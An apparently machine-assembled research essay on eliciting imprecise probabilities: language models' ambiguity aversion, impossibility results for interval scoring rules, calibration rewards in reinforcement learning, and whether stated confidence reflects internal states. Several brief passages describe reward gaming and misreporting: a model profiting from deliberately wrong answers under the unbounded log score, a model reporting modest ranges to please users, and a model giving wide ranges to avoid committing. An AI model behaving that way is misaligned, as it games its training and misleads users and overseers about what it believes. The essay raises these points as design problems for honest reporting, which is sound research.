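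Vinogradov and colleagues report that personal finances and expertise don't explain the pattern, but carelessness could produce something similar. People who answer the urn question at random may also name extreme inflation rates, which would leave the ambiguity-averse concentrated in the middle. In the first bag experiment, the single probabilities people stated were on average 5 points below the midpoints of their ranges. This is a small hint that a dislike of ambiguity affects single probabilities too, since it would lower them, but so would a slider that started at zero.

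One remedy is to have people compare two events that both have unknown odds, so that a dislike of unknown odds affects the choice less. Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025), in *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations*, ask people which of two ranges of inflation is more likely. Someone who thinks inflation will be between 0% and 20% might say it is more likely to be above 10% than below, then more likely to be below 15% than above, then more likely to be below 12.5% than above. The method would then put her median at 11.25%. But it produces a single precise distribution, so it can't show whether her belief was imprecise. If her probability intervals for the two ranges overlap, she may have no opinion about which is more likely, but she has to pick one.

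### Ellsberg's urns for language models

Language models have given nearly uniform answers to Ellsberg's choice. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) posed it 100 times to each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and all 400 answers showed ambiguity aversion. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found almost complete ambiguity aversion in small open models that reason before answering. These models are old or small, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models.

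These answers show which way the models lean but not how strongly. A model that gives red a 50% chance in both urns can choose the known one without giving up any expected winnings, so it may just be breaking a tie. Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied in most detail, otherwise followed expected value closely and showed little aversion to losses. Models seem to favour the safer option in a tie. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when a gamble and a sure payment had the same expected value, most models took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time.

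A researcher could measure the strength of a model's ambiguity attitude by finding its matching probability. To do this, the researcher would reduce the share of red balls in the known urn from 50% to 49%, then 45%, and so on, until the model switched to the unknown urn. The attitude is strong if the model switches only at 20%, but very weak if it switches at 49%, even if it chose the known urn 100 times out of 100 when the odds were even. The researcher should also change the colours and the story, because Ellsberg's example is famous and a model may repeat the answer it has read.

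To use matching probability intervals with a model, researchers would also need its attitude to unknown odds to be the same for the urn and the event. The existing evidence concerns risk, where the odds are known, and it is mixed. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models from most to least cautious on three tasks, and the order was the same each time once Grok 4 was left out. But the order could stay the same even if every model were more cautious on one task than on another, and such a shift would distort the inferred interval. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that models' appetite for risk depended heavily on how the scenario was worded, and the wording for an urn differs greatly from the wording for a football match.

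More choices won't necessarily help. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, showed that a realistic number of choices between uncertain options reveals little about a decision-maker's beliefs and values separately, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Adding choices with known odds solves the problem in theory, but in Helzner's simulations it made the estimates of value less than 1% more precise. The matching methods keep the prize fixed, so the value of money doesn't affect their results, but the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity still does.

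### Whether a model's bet means the same

The students in Paris could leave with €20 more if they chose well, but a chatbot that "bets" a dollar gains and loses nothing, and its reasoning sometimes reflects this. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned at length that it couldn't receive money, that "indifferent" might therefore be the correct answer, and that the user probably expected it to take the larger amount. It eventually took the $30, but this is weak evidence that it prefers more money, because its reasoning was mostly a guess about what the user wanted.

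Large surveys often ask people about imaginary bets too, but someone who imagines winning $100 can draw on experience of having and spending money. It is safer to treat a model's answer as a prediction of what a sensible person would choose, or of what the user wants to read, until there is evidence that the model acts on the same odds elsewhere. For example, a model that prefers a 60% chance of winning a draw from an urn to a bet that its code will run should also be inclined to test the code before submitting it.

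Imitation is easier to test. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read about how people had supposedly chosen among several lotteries before making their own choices. Some models read that most people had turned down an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, and others that most had accepted it. The same test could use Ellsberg's urns. If a model switched to the urn with the unknown mix after reading that most people prefer it, its earlier dislike of ambiguity would look more like imitation of people than an attitude of its own.

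Researchers can also test the matching method on models in a way that would be hard with people, because an instruction can change a model's attitude toward unknown odds while its evidence stays the same. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers to questions about preferences slightly more rational, by about 4 percentage points. A researcher could show a model the results of 20 draws from a bag, then tell it to avoid unknown odds in one conversation and to be indifferent to them in another. Its ordinary matching probabilities should change, but the interval inferred from urns with partly known odds should not. If the interval also changed, the researcher couldn't use it as a measure of belief, because either the instruction had changed the model's beliefs about the bag or the method had failed to remove the effect of the attitude.

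## Whether truthful intervals can be rewarded

A scoring rule would be much quicker than inferring a range from bets, since the forecaster would only have to state a range and wait for the outcome. The Brier score rewards honest point probabilities, but no rule does the same for ranges without some drawback, and the known workarounds don't suit language model training.

### Simple scores that fail

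Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is between 60% and 80%, and can't narrow it further. We can extend the Brier penalty to her range in several obvious ways. The table gives the penalty for each, first if it rains and then if it stays dry.

| What the rule scores | 60% to 80% | 70% | 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| The midpoint, plus a tenth of the width | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.35 / 0.35 |
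| The most accurate number in the range | 0.04 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0 / 0 |
| Both ends, averaged | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

If a rule scores only the midpoint of a range, the width has no effect on the score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) point out in *Scoring imprecise credences* that a flat 50% and the vacuous interval (0 to 100%) then get the same score, so a forecaster has no reason to report one over the other. If the rule adds any penalty for width, reporting 70% scores better than reporting an honest range centred on 70%, whatever the outcome. Averaging the scores of the two endpoints has the same effect, because it adds the square of half the width to the midpoint's penalty. If the rule scores only the most accurate number in the range, no other report can beat the vacuous interval. The same is true when the Winkler score is applied to single outcomes.

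A penalty for width can be just large enough to stop people from saying "0% to 100%" and still reward an untruthful range. Suppose the rule scores the most accurate number in the range and adds 0.336 times the width. A forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 70% then minimizes her total expected penalty by reporting 56% to 76%, which gives 0.202, compared with 0.21 for reporting 70%. Her range is 20 points wide although her belief has no width. The width depends on the size of the width penalty, so it doesn't measure how vague her belief is.

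### Why no rule works for every belief

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the shortest proof that these failures are unavoidable. The proof assumes that the score is a single number that depends only on the report and the outcome, and that one rule has to work for every belief, from a single probability to the vacuous interval. It also requires the forecaster to prefer the honest report to any other, meaning that the honest report's expected penalty is at least as low under every probability in her range.

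Write $C(R,1)$ for the penalty on a report $R$ if it rains and $C(R,0)$ for the penalty if it stays dry, and take any probability $p$ inside $R$. Someone whose belief is the range $R$ must not gain, under $p$, by reporting $p$ alone. Someone who believes exactly $p$ must not gain by reporting $R$. Both conditions hold only if the expected penalties are equal:

$$p\,C(R,1)+(1-p)\,C(R,0)=p\,C(p,1)+(1-p)\,C(p,0)$$

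So a person who is certain the chance is 70% can report "60% to 80%" without lowering their expected score, which means the rule can't be strictly proper.

The same premises also rule out almost every rule that is merely proper. The extra expected penalty for saying "70%" instead of "0% to 100%" can't be negative under any probability, or someone with a vacuous belief would have a reason to say "70%". Under a probability of 70% it is zero, by the equation above. But the extra penalty is linear in the probability, and a straight line that is zero at 70% and never negative between 0 and 1 must be zero throughout. "70%" and "0% to 100%" therefore receive the same penalty whether or not the event happens, and the argument extends to every range.

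Singh and colleagues conclude that the score must be the same for all reports. A small exception, which doesn't help with ranges, is that a rule can still add a penalty for being certain and wrong, because the straight line for a report of exactly 0% or 100% touches zero only at its end.

The proof depends on its strict definition of preference. A forecaster with a range of 60% to 80% often can't rank two reports by that definition, because one does better if the chance is 60% and the other if it is 80%. A weaker requirement is that no other report does better than the honest one under every probability in her range. Midpoint scoring meets this requirement, but a flat 62% also passes, so the requirement allows honest reports without rewarding them.

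### The version for continuous scores

Changing the notion of preference isn't enough to escape an older result. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to lower and upper probabilities, and in 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued score for such forecasts is strictly proper.In a more general version of the theorem, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that six premises contradict one another:

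- Beliefs can be ranges.
- The score is a single number.
- It depends only on the belief and on what happens.
- Similar ranges get similar scores.
- If a forecaster finds one report acceptable, she also accepts any report that does at least as well whatever happens.
- She finds only her own belief acceptable.

Suppose two different ranges get the same penalty if it rains. One of them must get a penalty no larger than the other's if it stays dry. Someone who believes the other range could then report this one instead and never get a larger penalty, which contradicts the last premise. A strict rule must therefore give every range a different penalty for rain. But a range consists of two numbers that can vary separately, and no continuous rule can assign a different single number to every such pair.

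Allowing infinite penalties or a few jumps in the score doesn't help. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the score would have to jump somewhere within every small neighbourhood of ranges.

They therefore drop the last premise and let a forecaster regard other reports as equally good. But if they add a few other conditions, such as requiring a range closer to the truth at every point to score better, each range gets the same score as some single probability between its ends. For example, a rule that meets these conditions could score each range by its midpoint.

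Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reached a similar conclusion from different premises. She requires a score for ranges to agree with a plausible, continuous score for point probabilities and to have the same best and worst values. She also requires that no report be beaten, meaning that no other report does better in one case and at least as well in the other. For any range, some point probability gets the same score if it rains. The two must also get the same score if it stays dry, or one would beat the other.

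Averaging the penalties at the two ends of the range breaks the last condition. A range of 60% to 80% then gets a penalty of 0.10 if it rains, the same as a point forecast of 68.4%. If it stays dry, the range gets a larger penalty than the point forecast, 0.50 compared with 0.47.

Schoenfield shows that giving a vague belief a vague score, such as a set of penalties instead of a number, doesn't rescue the standard examples. A range centred on 50%, such as 30% to 70%, is in the same position whether a coin lands heads or tails, and so is a flat 50%. If either scored better than the other on heads, it would also score better on tails, so neither can. A set of penalties would also be hard to use as a payment.

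These results don't show that imprecise beliefs are unreasonable. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the reason for having a range is the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. They are equally accurate on this point, so a score that compares a belief with the truth can't show that the historian has better grounds.

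### Fitting the rule to the forecaster

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, accepts the theorems but gives up the demand that one rule suit every belief. His rules balance two aims, which are to leave accurate probabilities open and to rule out inaccurate ones. The penalty is a weighted average of the best and worst scores in the range. With the Brier score, a range from $l$ to $u$ and a weight $w$ on the best score, it is

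$$w(1-u)^2+(1-w)(1-l)^2\ \text{ if it rains},\qquad w\,l^2+(1-w)\,u^2\ \text{ if it stays dry}$$

If $w$ is one half or less, every range loses to some point probability whatever happens. If $w$ is higher but below 1, the only ranges that no other report beats are those on a single curve:

$$\frac{u/(1-u)}{l/(1-l)}=\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2$$

With a weight of 0.7, these include 10% to 38%, 30% to 70%, and 50% to 84%. Konek thinks rules should exclude some ranges in this way, because people who care more about avoiding error should have wider ranges. On his view, two people with the same evidence can reasonably have ranges of different widths.

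For elicitation, he proposes fitting the rule to each forecaster with help from other methods. He notes that ordinary scoring rules need fitting too. For example, if someone with £3 and logarithmic utility believes three outcomes have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, she does best under the Brier score by reporting 13.6%, 24.3% and 62.1%.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but a tester can measure how someone values money without knowing her beliefs about the weather. To choose the weight in Konek's rule, the tester needs to know roughly how wide the forecaster's range is, which is what the score was supposed to measure. For example, the range 60% to 80% is unbeaten only at a weight of about 0.62, and 50% to 90% only at 0.75. Even with the right weight, the forecaster needs some way of choosing among the unbeaten ranges. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* makes a related point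 about justification, concluding that only some accuracy measures, paired with only some decision rules, recommend imprecise beliefs.

A fixed weight also works badly for the coin and the match. With a weight of 0.7, the range 30% to 70% receives a penalty of 0.21 whatever the outcome, while a flat 50% receives 0.25. The coin forecaster has excellent evidence for 50%, but would get a lower penalty by claiming the same vague range as someone who has never heard of either team.

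### Announcing how the decision-maker will use the range

In Singh and colleagues' first solution, the decision-maker who will act on the forecast tells the forecaster how he deals with ranges before she reports. He might say, for example, that he plans for the worst case. He then pays her a share of what his decision earns, possibly with a fixed fee. She can't rank reports using her range alone, so she uses his method to evaluate her own pay.

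Suppose a festival organizer can hire a tent that gains him $50 if it rains and loses him $50 if it doesn't. The forecaster gets a tenth of any gain and bears a tenth of any loss. The organizer plans for the worst case, so if she believes the chance of rain is 60% to 80% and reports that range, he calculates with 60%, expects to gain $10, and hires the tent. Judging by the same worst case, she expects $1 from the honest report and nothing from a report that talks him out of the tent, so she can't do better than to be honest.

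But she would earn the same by reporting "60%", "55% to 95%" or "100%", because all of them lead him to hire the tent. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper. If the organizer had finer choices, such as how much of the field to cover, many of these reports would earn different amounts. The problem would remain, though, because a worst-case planner acts on any range as if he had some single probability within it, and the forecaster could report just that number and earn the same.

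Singh and colleagues prove that scoring cannot be strictly proper under any announced method that respects unanimity. Such a method ranks one action above another whenever the first has higher expected utility under every probability in the range. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, had already studied worst-case scoring, which is also proper but not strictly proper. They also found that the best-scoring imprecise forecast need not be calibrated, whereas the best-scoring point forecast is.

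### Drawing the method at random

A forecaster who knows which number the decision-maker will take from her range can report that number alone. In Singh and colleagues' second solution, the decision-maker tells the forecaster only the probability of using each method for picking the number, then randomly chooses a method after she has reported.

In the simplest case with two bounds, the organizer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads he uses the lower bound, and if it lands tails he uses the upper. The forecaster pays the Brier penalty on whichever he uses. Following Singh and colleagues, she judges the heads case by the lower end of her own belief, 60%, and the tails case by the upper end, 80%. Her expected penalty for reporting $l$ to $u$ is

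$$\tfrac12\left[(l-0.6)^2+0.24\right]+\tfrac12\left[(u-0.8)^2+0.16\right]$$

The minimum is 0.20, and she reaches it only by reporting exactly 60% to 80%. The general rule draws from all weighted averages of the distributions at the corners of the set, and reporting the set honestly is again the single best choice.

The weak point is the assumption that she judges rain by 60% if the coin lands heads and by 80% if it lands tails. The coin has nothing to do with the weather. She could instead work out her average penalty over the two tosses, first for rain and then for a dry day:

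| Report | Expected penalty, judged by the end drawn | Average if it rains | Average if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On this second view, the rule averages the penalties at the two ends, and a forecast of 70% gets a penalty 0.01 lower than the honest range does, whatever the weather. The impossibility theorem applies again, because the average penalty is an ordinary continuous score. The draw therefore restores strictness only for a forecaster who lets the decision-maker's method determine which of her probabilities counts in each case. Someone whose beliefs don't favour any number between 60% and 80% over another might accept this as a convention, but it would be hard to persuade her that she has to.

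### Training models to state their confidence

Developers face the same problem when training a language model to report honestly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program rewards them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. When answers can be checked, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong guesses are not penalized, so training does not encourage the model to admit doubt.

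*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward. The model also states a confidence $q$, and loses the Brier penalty on it. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term makes the true probability the best confidence to state. The first term rewards giving the answer most likely to be right, since an answer with an honest 70% confidence receives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for an honest 60%. Damani and colleagues prove that combining correctness with any bounded proper scoring rule gives both incentives. In their experiments, their method improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

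The bound on the penalty matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that with the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no limit, a model could profit from deliberately wrong answers. If its best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

Three papers from 2026 build on this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* uses it as background for training models to reason about distributions of answers, because ordinary training can leave a model giving mostly one answer. *RL-ARC* has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* studies the choice of reward.

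*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an even simpler reward, used in an open reimplementation of the training behind Jev, the model designed to output probabilities. The program picks an option at random according to the model's probabilities. If the option is right, the reward is 1 minus its probability. If it is wrong, the reward is the negative of its probability. For an option with a 70% probability, the reward is therefore 0.3 or −0.7. If such options are right 70% of the time, the average reward is zero and training doesn't change the probability. If they are right 80% of the time, the average reward is 0.1 and training raises the probability.

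In symbols, let $p_a$ be the probability of option $a$, and let $c_a$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The average update is

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\log p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(c_a-p_a)^2$$

which is half the step that would reduce the Brier penalty directly.

Each of these confidence rewards scores a point probability. If a developer asked for a range and applied Damani and colleagues' reward to its midpoint, training would correct the midpoint, but the reward would not depend on the width, which might just follow patterns the model had already learned.

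### What a reward for ranges would need

Replacing the midpoint with a more sophisticated score isn't enough, because single outcomes can't reveal a range or a second-order distribution. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and for questions that the model can't tell apart, that average depends only on the report and the share of "yes" outcomes. With Konek's rule and a weight of 0.62, training would lead the model to report "60% to 80%" wherever the event happens 71% of the time, and "38% to 62%" wherever it happens half the time. These ranges would add no information to a point probability, even though they would look informative.

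Scoring one end of the interval at random fails for the same reason. Training averages over the random draws, and rain is equally frequent whichever end is scored. If it rains on 70% of such days, both ends move to 70%. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their rule in machine learning to future work, and this averaging is the main difficulty that work would have to overcome.

One solution is to train the two ends on different data. Suppose the same forecast serves several towns, and on days that the model can't distinguish, it rains 60% of the time in the driest town and 80% in the wettest. The program could score the lower end only against the driest town and the upper end only against the wettest. The formula for the coin toss would then describe real frequencies, and the best report would be 60% to 80%. The range would have a clear but narrow meaning, because it would cover only differences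 between the towns the developer chose to include.

Another option is to score each range against pairs of outcomes that share the same probability, where such pairs exist. But simulated tasks with known probabilities seem the most practical place to start, because the program can compare the range with the probability itself, and the Winkler score works as it does for any other quantity. Suppose the right probability is 76.5% and the model must give a 90% interval for it. A range of 70% to 85% gets a penalty of 0.15, the vacuous interval of 0% to 100% gets 1, and a range of 40% to 60% gets about 3.5, so empty ranges and false precision both score worse than an informative range that contains the right probability.

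This reward would favor different ranges for the coin and the match. If every simulated coin is fair, the best range for a coin is exactly 50%. If the strengths of unknown teams vary so that Red's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%, the best range for a match is 23% to 77%. The model would learn how far the right probability tends to lie from its estimate, which is closer to a summary of a second-order distribution than to a credal set. It would learn this from the developer's simulations, and the reward doesn't guarantee that the widths would still be right for an election or a medical diagnosis, where nobody knows the probability.

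## Whether the report reflects what the model believes

A model trained on simulated matches might answer "23% to 77%" about two unknown teams simply because that range scored well in training. Someone who calls such a range honest may be making any of three claims. The first is that the range is accurate, meaning that it fits what happens or contains the right probability where somebody knows it. The second is that the range is faithful, meaning that it matches an internal state of the model that exists apart from the report and also affects what the model does. The third is that this state is itself imprecise, so no single number describes it.

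A report can be accurate without being faithful to what the model believes. Suppose a model acts in every way as if Red had a 70% chance of winning, but reports "60% to 80%" because users like modest answers. The range may well be accurate, but it misdescribes the model's belief. A report can also be faithful but inaccurate, as when a model sincerely reports a mistaken belief. Honesty concerns faithfulness, but the usual argument for ranges also assumes that the model's belief is imprecise. If the belief amounts to exactly 70%, the honest report is "70%".

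### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence. At each position in the text, a language model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, which can draw on earlier text but not later text. The line break after the answer comes before the request, so any information about confidence in the activations there must have formed without the request.

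Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's confidence rating depends partly on information stored at the line break before it. When they copied the activations there from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was the same. Copying between two questions with equally high confidence had much less effect. They also blocked information in the question and answer from directly reaching the position where the model writes its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking information from the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings still did not change, so the model probably has other ways to arrive at the same rating, as the researchers acknowledge.

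The stored assessment also contained more information than the probabilities the model had given to the words of its answer. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. So stated confidence matches an internal state to some degree.

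A model's stated confidence may not reflect its internal estimate of how likely it is to be correct, which is what a user would most like to know. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found two patterns in the activations of small open models, one that predicts how often the model answers a question correctly and one that predicts the confidence it states. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy pattern had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of correct answers in 50 attempts. But the two patterns were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to express it in its stated confidence.

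Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues could read both correctness and confidence from positions where changing the activations didn't affect the model's confidence rating. It seems safe to say that these models contain several signals related to confidence, and that the one behind their stated confidence isn't the most accurate.

### Whether stated confidence guides behaviour

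If an internal state counts as a belief, it should affect more than the words "I am 80% confident". In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether models withhold answers when their confidence is low. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose one of the four, and later saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

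GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence, computed from the probabilities it gave the options, was the best predictor of whether it would abstain, far better than the difficulty of the question. In all four models, the confidence they stated in words also helped predict abstaining, even after accounting for computed confidence, although it was worse than computed confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

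To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma by adding a pattern of high or low confidence to its activations as it chose. Abstaining fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. This large swing is less surprising given how they built the pattern. They compared questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over the abstain option with questions where the preference was weak, so the pattern partly captures the choice to abstain itself. It also comes from option probabilities, not from stated confidence.

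Kumaran (2026) studied stated confidence directly in a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, without being told that they would later decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Confidence computed from option probabilities showed no such gap.

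Part of a gap like this could arise simply because a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some level. Its confidence would then predict whether it answers well, even if that confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the models that don't reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, steering along a pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, mainly by making it abstain more.

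Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to stand by an answer. A sincere but mistaken belief would produce the same results, since people also act on false beliefs when they are convinced of them. On either reading, the results support the claim that stated confidence reflects what the model believes more strongly than the claim that it is accurate.

Gemma 4's internal state may be closer to a yes or a no than to a precise probability. Right after the model had answered, and before it had seen the choice to abstain, its activations predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. Along the line that best separated the two decisions, the questions fell into two clusters with 84.3% and 15.7% of the total. These were almost exactly the shares of answers the model went on to commit to and withhold. If the state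 is that close to a yes or a no, "72%" is too detailed a report of it, and so is "65% to 80%". But Kumaran chose the line because it separates the two decisions, so some clustering along it was to be expected.

In all of these studies, researchers asked for a single rating, either a number or a category such as "almost certain". The results provide no direct evidence about whether a model has a range to report.

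### Training models to report faithfully

The rewards for calibrated confidence that Damani and colleagues and others have developed compare a model's stated confidence with whether it was right. Another line of research compares it with the share of repeated answers that agree, which researchers call the model's "intrinsic confidence". Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, had a second model judge how decisive each statement sounds, from 0 to 1, and scored a response with $N$ statements by

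$$F = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{intrinsic confidence}_n\bigr|$$

If 14 of 20 repeated answers agree with a statement, its intrinsic confidence is 0.7. The statement scores 0.7 if the model presents it as plain fact, which has a decisiveness of 1, and scores 1 if the model adds a "probably" and the judge rates its decisiveness at 0.7.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, giving every level of intrinsic confidence equal weight. Without special instructions, the models averaged 0.36–0.54, about what a model would score if it always sounded certain, since the gap between how certain it sounded and its intrinsic confidence would average 0.5. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the averages to 0.50–0.62, and more elaborate prompts raised them further. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026)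 gives 0.5–0.7 as typical of the best current models.

A model can score well on this scale without telling the user which answers to trust. One that sounded exactly half-certain about everything would have an average gap of 0.25 and, by the same formula, score 0.75, better than any of those averages. A good score is therefore convincing only if it comes with a correlation between how sure the model sounds and how consistently it answers. That correlation was weak for most of the 16 models.

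Methods meant to make confidence more accurate can make it less faithful by this measure. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.57 to 0.21 when the prompt had it gather facts and reflect before answering. The two aims conflict most clearly when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because it must then sound certain to be faithful to its repeated answers, even though expressing doubt would be more accurate.

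Training works better than prompting, at least in small models. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, collected a model's own answers, added hedges according to how much the answers varied, and trained the model on the result. They aimed to change how the model words its answers without changing the answers themselves. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for stating a confidence close to their intrinsic confidence. They also had the model predict how faithful its confidence statements were, and gave more weight to good responses when that prediction was right.

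Training with both the reward and the self-prediction raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83 on a revised version of the faithfulness score. Training with the same reward but without the self-prediction raised Llama to 0.77 and lowered Qwen to 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61, both with prompts written to elicit faithful answers. The small models were trained on one set of trivia questions and kept most of the gain on mathematics and science.

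Training of this kind doesn't always succeed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result from a pre-registered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its own consistency as a confidence. Models of about that size state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, so training has a lot to correct.

Even where the training works, it does not support the use of ranges. Agreement among repeated answers is a single number, so a model that reports it accurately will give "70%", not "60% to 80%". With only 20 repetitions, the number is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but that is the researcher's uncertainty about the model, and more repetitions would reduce it. It is also debatable whether agreement measures belief. Claude's forecasts for cancer trials barely varied between runs, but few people would conclude that it was nearly certain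 of the exact percentages.

### Whether the question creates the answer

A sceptic could object that asking for a range produces one even when the respondent had none in mind. People who have never thought about a matter can still fill in boxes marked "lowest" and "highest", and the width of their range may then come from how the question is asked. For instance, the dementia interviewers' example ranges may have suggested how wide a range ought to be.

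Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, asked 3,017 Americans for their expectations on various subjects and, after each answer, whether they had held at least a rough expectation before the survey or formed it only then. 60% said they already had one for inflation, about half for the risk of a recession, 35% for economic growth, and 30% for the central bank's interest rate. Among German managers, 81% reported an earlier expectation about inflation.

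People seem able to answer this follow-up question sensibly. In a smaller test, people reported an earlier view in 97% of answers on matters such as whether their own life will end, compared with 8% on matters such as who will win the Malaysian football league. Andre and colleagues had some people think about inflation, and the next day those people were 22.5 percentage points more likely than a control group to report an earlier expectation.

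Answers formed on the spot were easier to influence. Before forecasting the stock market, some British respondents read a passing example of a 2% return, and others read one of a 20% return. The higher figure raised forecasts by 4.9 points among people with no earlier expectation and by 2.6 points among the rest. People without an earlier expectation also reacted more strongly to an expert forecast of inflation, but the effect on them faded faster over the next few days.

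A language model usually starts each conversation afresh, so asking what it expected "before today's survey" makes little sense. Researchers can vary the question instead. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models for the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, with and without one added piece of information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a water-throwing festival nearby would make that less likely. Jhang introduced the added information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and asked for either one estimate or five estimates with weights.

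In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, the probabilities moved 2 to 9 points further when the model had "learned" the information than when "someone" had said it. This may be reasonable, because hearsay is weaker evidence. Changing the number of estimates tests the sceptic's objection more cleanly, because the evidence stays the same, and this change in format clearly affected the answers. Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in every set-up, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In some set-ups it also made the models much less responsive to the new information, by up to 13.7 points.

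Still, an answer formed on request can be a real belief if it is stable and the person acts on it. Few people have ever worked out 17 times 24, but those who do get 408 each time and will rely on it when they pay a bill. By that standard, Andre and colleagues found a difference of degree between people who already had an expectation and people who didn't. Even those with an earlier expectation moved toward the example they had read. Among those without one, a higher forecast for the stock market still went with a larger planned investment, though the link was only a little over half as strong as in the other group.

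The activations at the line break are evidence against the sceptic's strongest claim about models, that nothing resembling confidence exists until the user asks for it. But they show only that the material for a single rating exists in advance. The model could still generate the width of a range only as it writes the second number. To test this with a variant of the copying experiment, researchers could take two questions for which the model gives ranges with the same midpoint but different widths, and copy the activations at the line break from one to the other. If the width changes but the midpoint doesn't, the model had something like a width before anyone asked for it.

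### Telling evasion from ignorance

A model can also give a wide range to avoid committing to a more precise answer. Wider ranges miss less often, so a developer who penalized only misses would train a model to give wide ranges whatever it had learned. The German firms that gave ranges out of caution had a similar motive.

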